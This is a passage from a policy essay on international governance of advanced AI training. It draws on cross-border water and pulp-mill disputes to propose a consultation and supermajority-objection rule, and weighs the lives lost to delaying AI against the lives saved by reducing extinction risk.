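
The law on cross-border harm avoids this by requiring consultation instead of consent. France wanted to divert water from Lake Lanoux, a lake in the Pyrenees that fed a river flowing into Spain. In 1957 a tribunal held that France had to consult Spain in good faith and take its interests into account, but did not need its agreement. Similarly, in *Pulp Mills*, Uruguay could not build during the negotiations but could once they had failed.

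A duty to consult other states without giving them a veto may be too weak for AI. Extinction, unlike river pollution, can't be reversed, so the states exposed to that risk have a better claim to a veto than Spain had against France over Lake Lanoux or Argentina had against Uruguay over pulp mills. Consultation can also be a formality, as the Marshallese found when they petitioned the UN Trusteeship Council in 1954 to stop US nuclear tests.

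A workable rule would prevent any single government from blocking a project without letting the builder judge its own case. Before training a system above an agreed threshold, the builder would have to show other states its assessment. If a large majority objected, say two-thirds, training would wait until an independent body had decided whether the builder had met the agreed safety conditions. The institution in the September Call could grow into something like this, since its proposed tasks already include verification and convening states at capability thresholds.

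The great powers would need a reason to accept such a rule. The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial model, but the weak enforcement of its promise to negotiate disarmament is a warning. States outside the race have some leverage because they buy AI services, and some of them make equipment and materials essential for producing advanced chips. If enough of them made access to their markets depend on outside testing, as Aguirre proposes, companies would have a commercial reason to agree to it. A small country acting alone would probably just lose access to the services.

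### Lives lost to delay

The objection that safety advocates most often overlook is that delaying AI could lead to more deaths. About 60 million people die every year, and a sufficiently capable AI might find treatments for much of what kills them. If it prevented a tenth of those deaths, holding it back for a year would mean 6 million more deaths.

The number is very large, but the population at risk is larger, at 8.2 billion. Cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save 8.2 million lives on average, not counting anyone born later. A year's delay therefore saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it cuts the chance by more than about 0.07 points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, that threshold rises to about 0.37 points, which is still much smaller than the 5 per cent chance of extinction that AI researchers typically give in surveys.

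The case for a pause depends on whether it reduces the risk. If nobody learns how to control AI during the pause, just as many people die because of the delay, and it may save no one. The objection is therefore a good reason to require research during any pause, set an end date, and lift the pause when developers can meet the agreed conditions.

The loss from delay is also probably smaller than these figures suggest. Researchers could still use existing models to look for drugs under limits on the next general system, and new drugs need years of trials however quickly someone designs them. Many of the people who die each year have treatable illnesses but live in places without enough doctors. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework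 to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A government that wants to save lives quickly could help pay for those pools now, without waiting for a more dangerous system.
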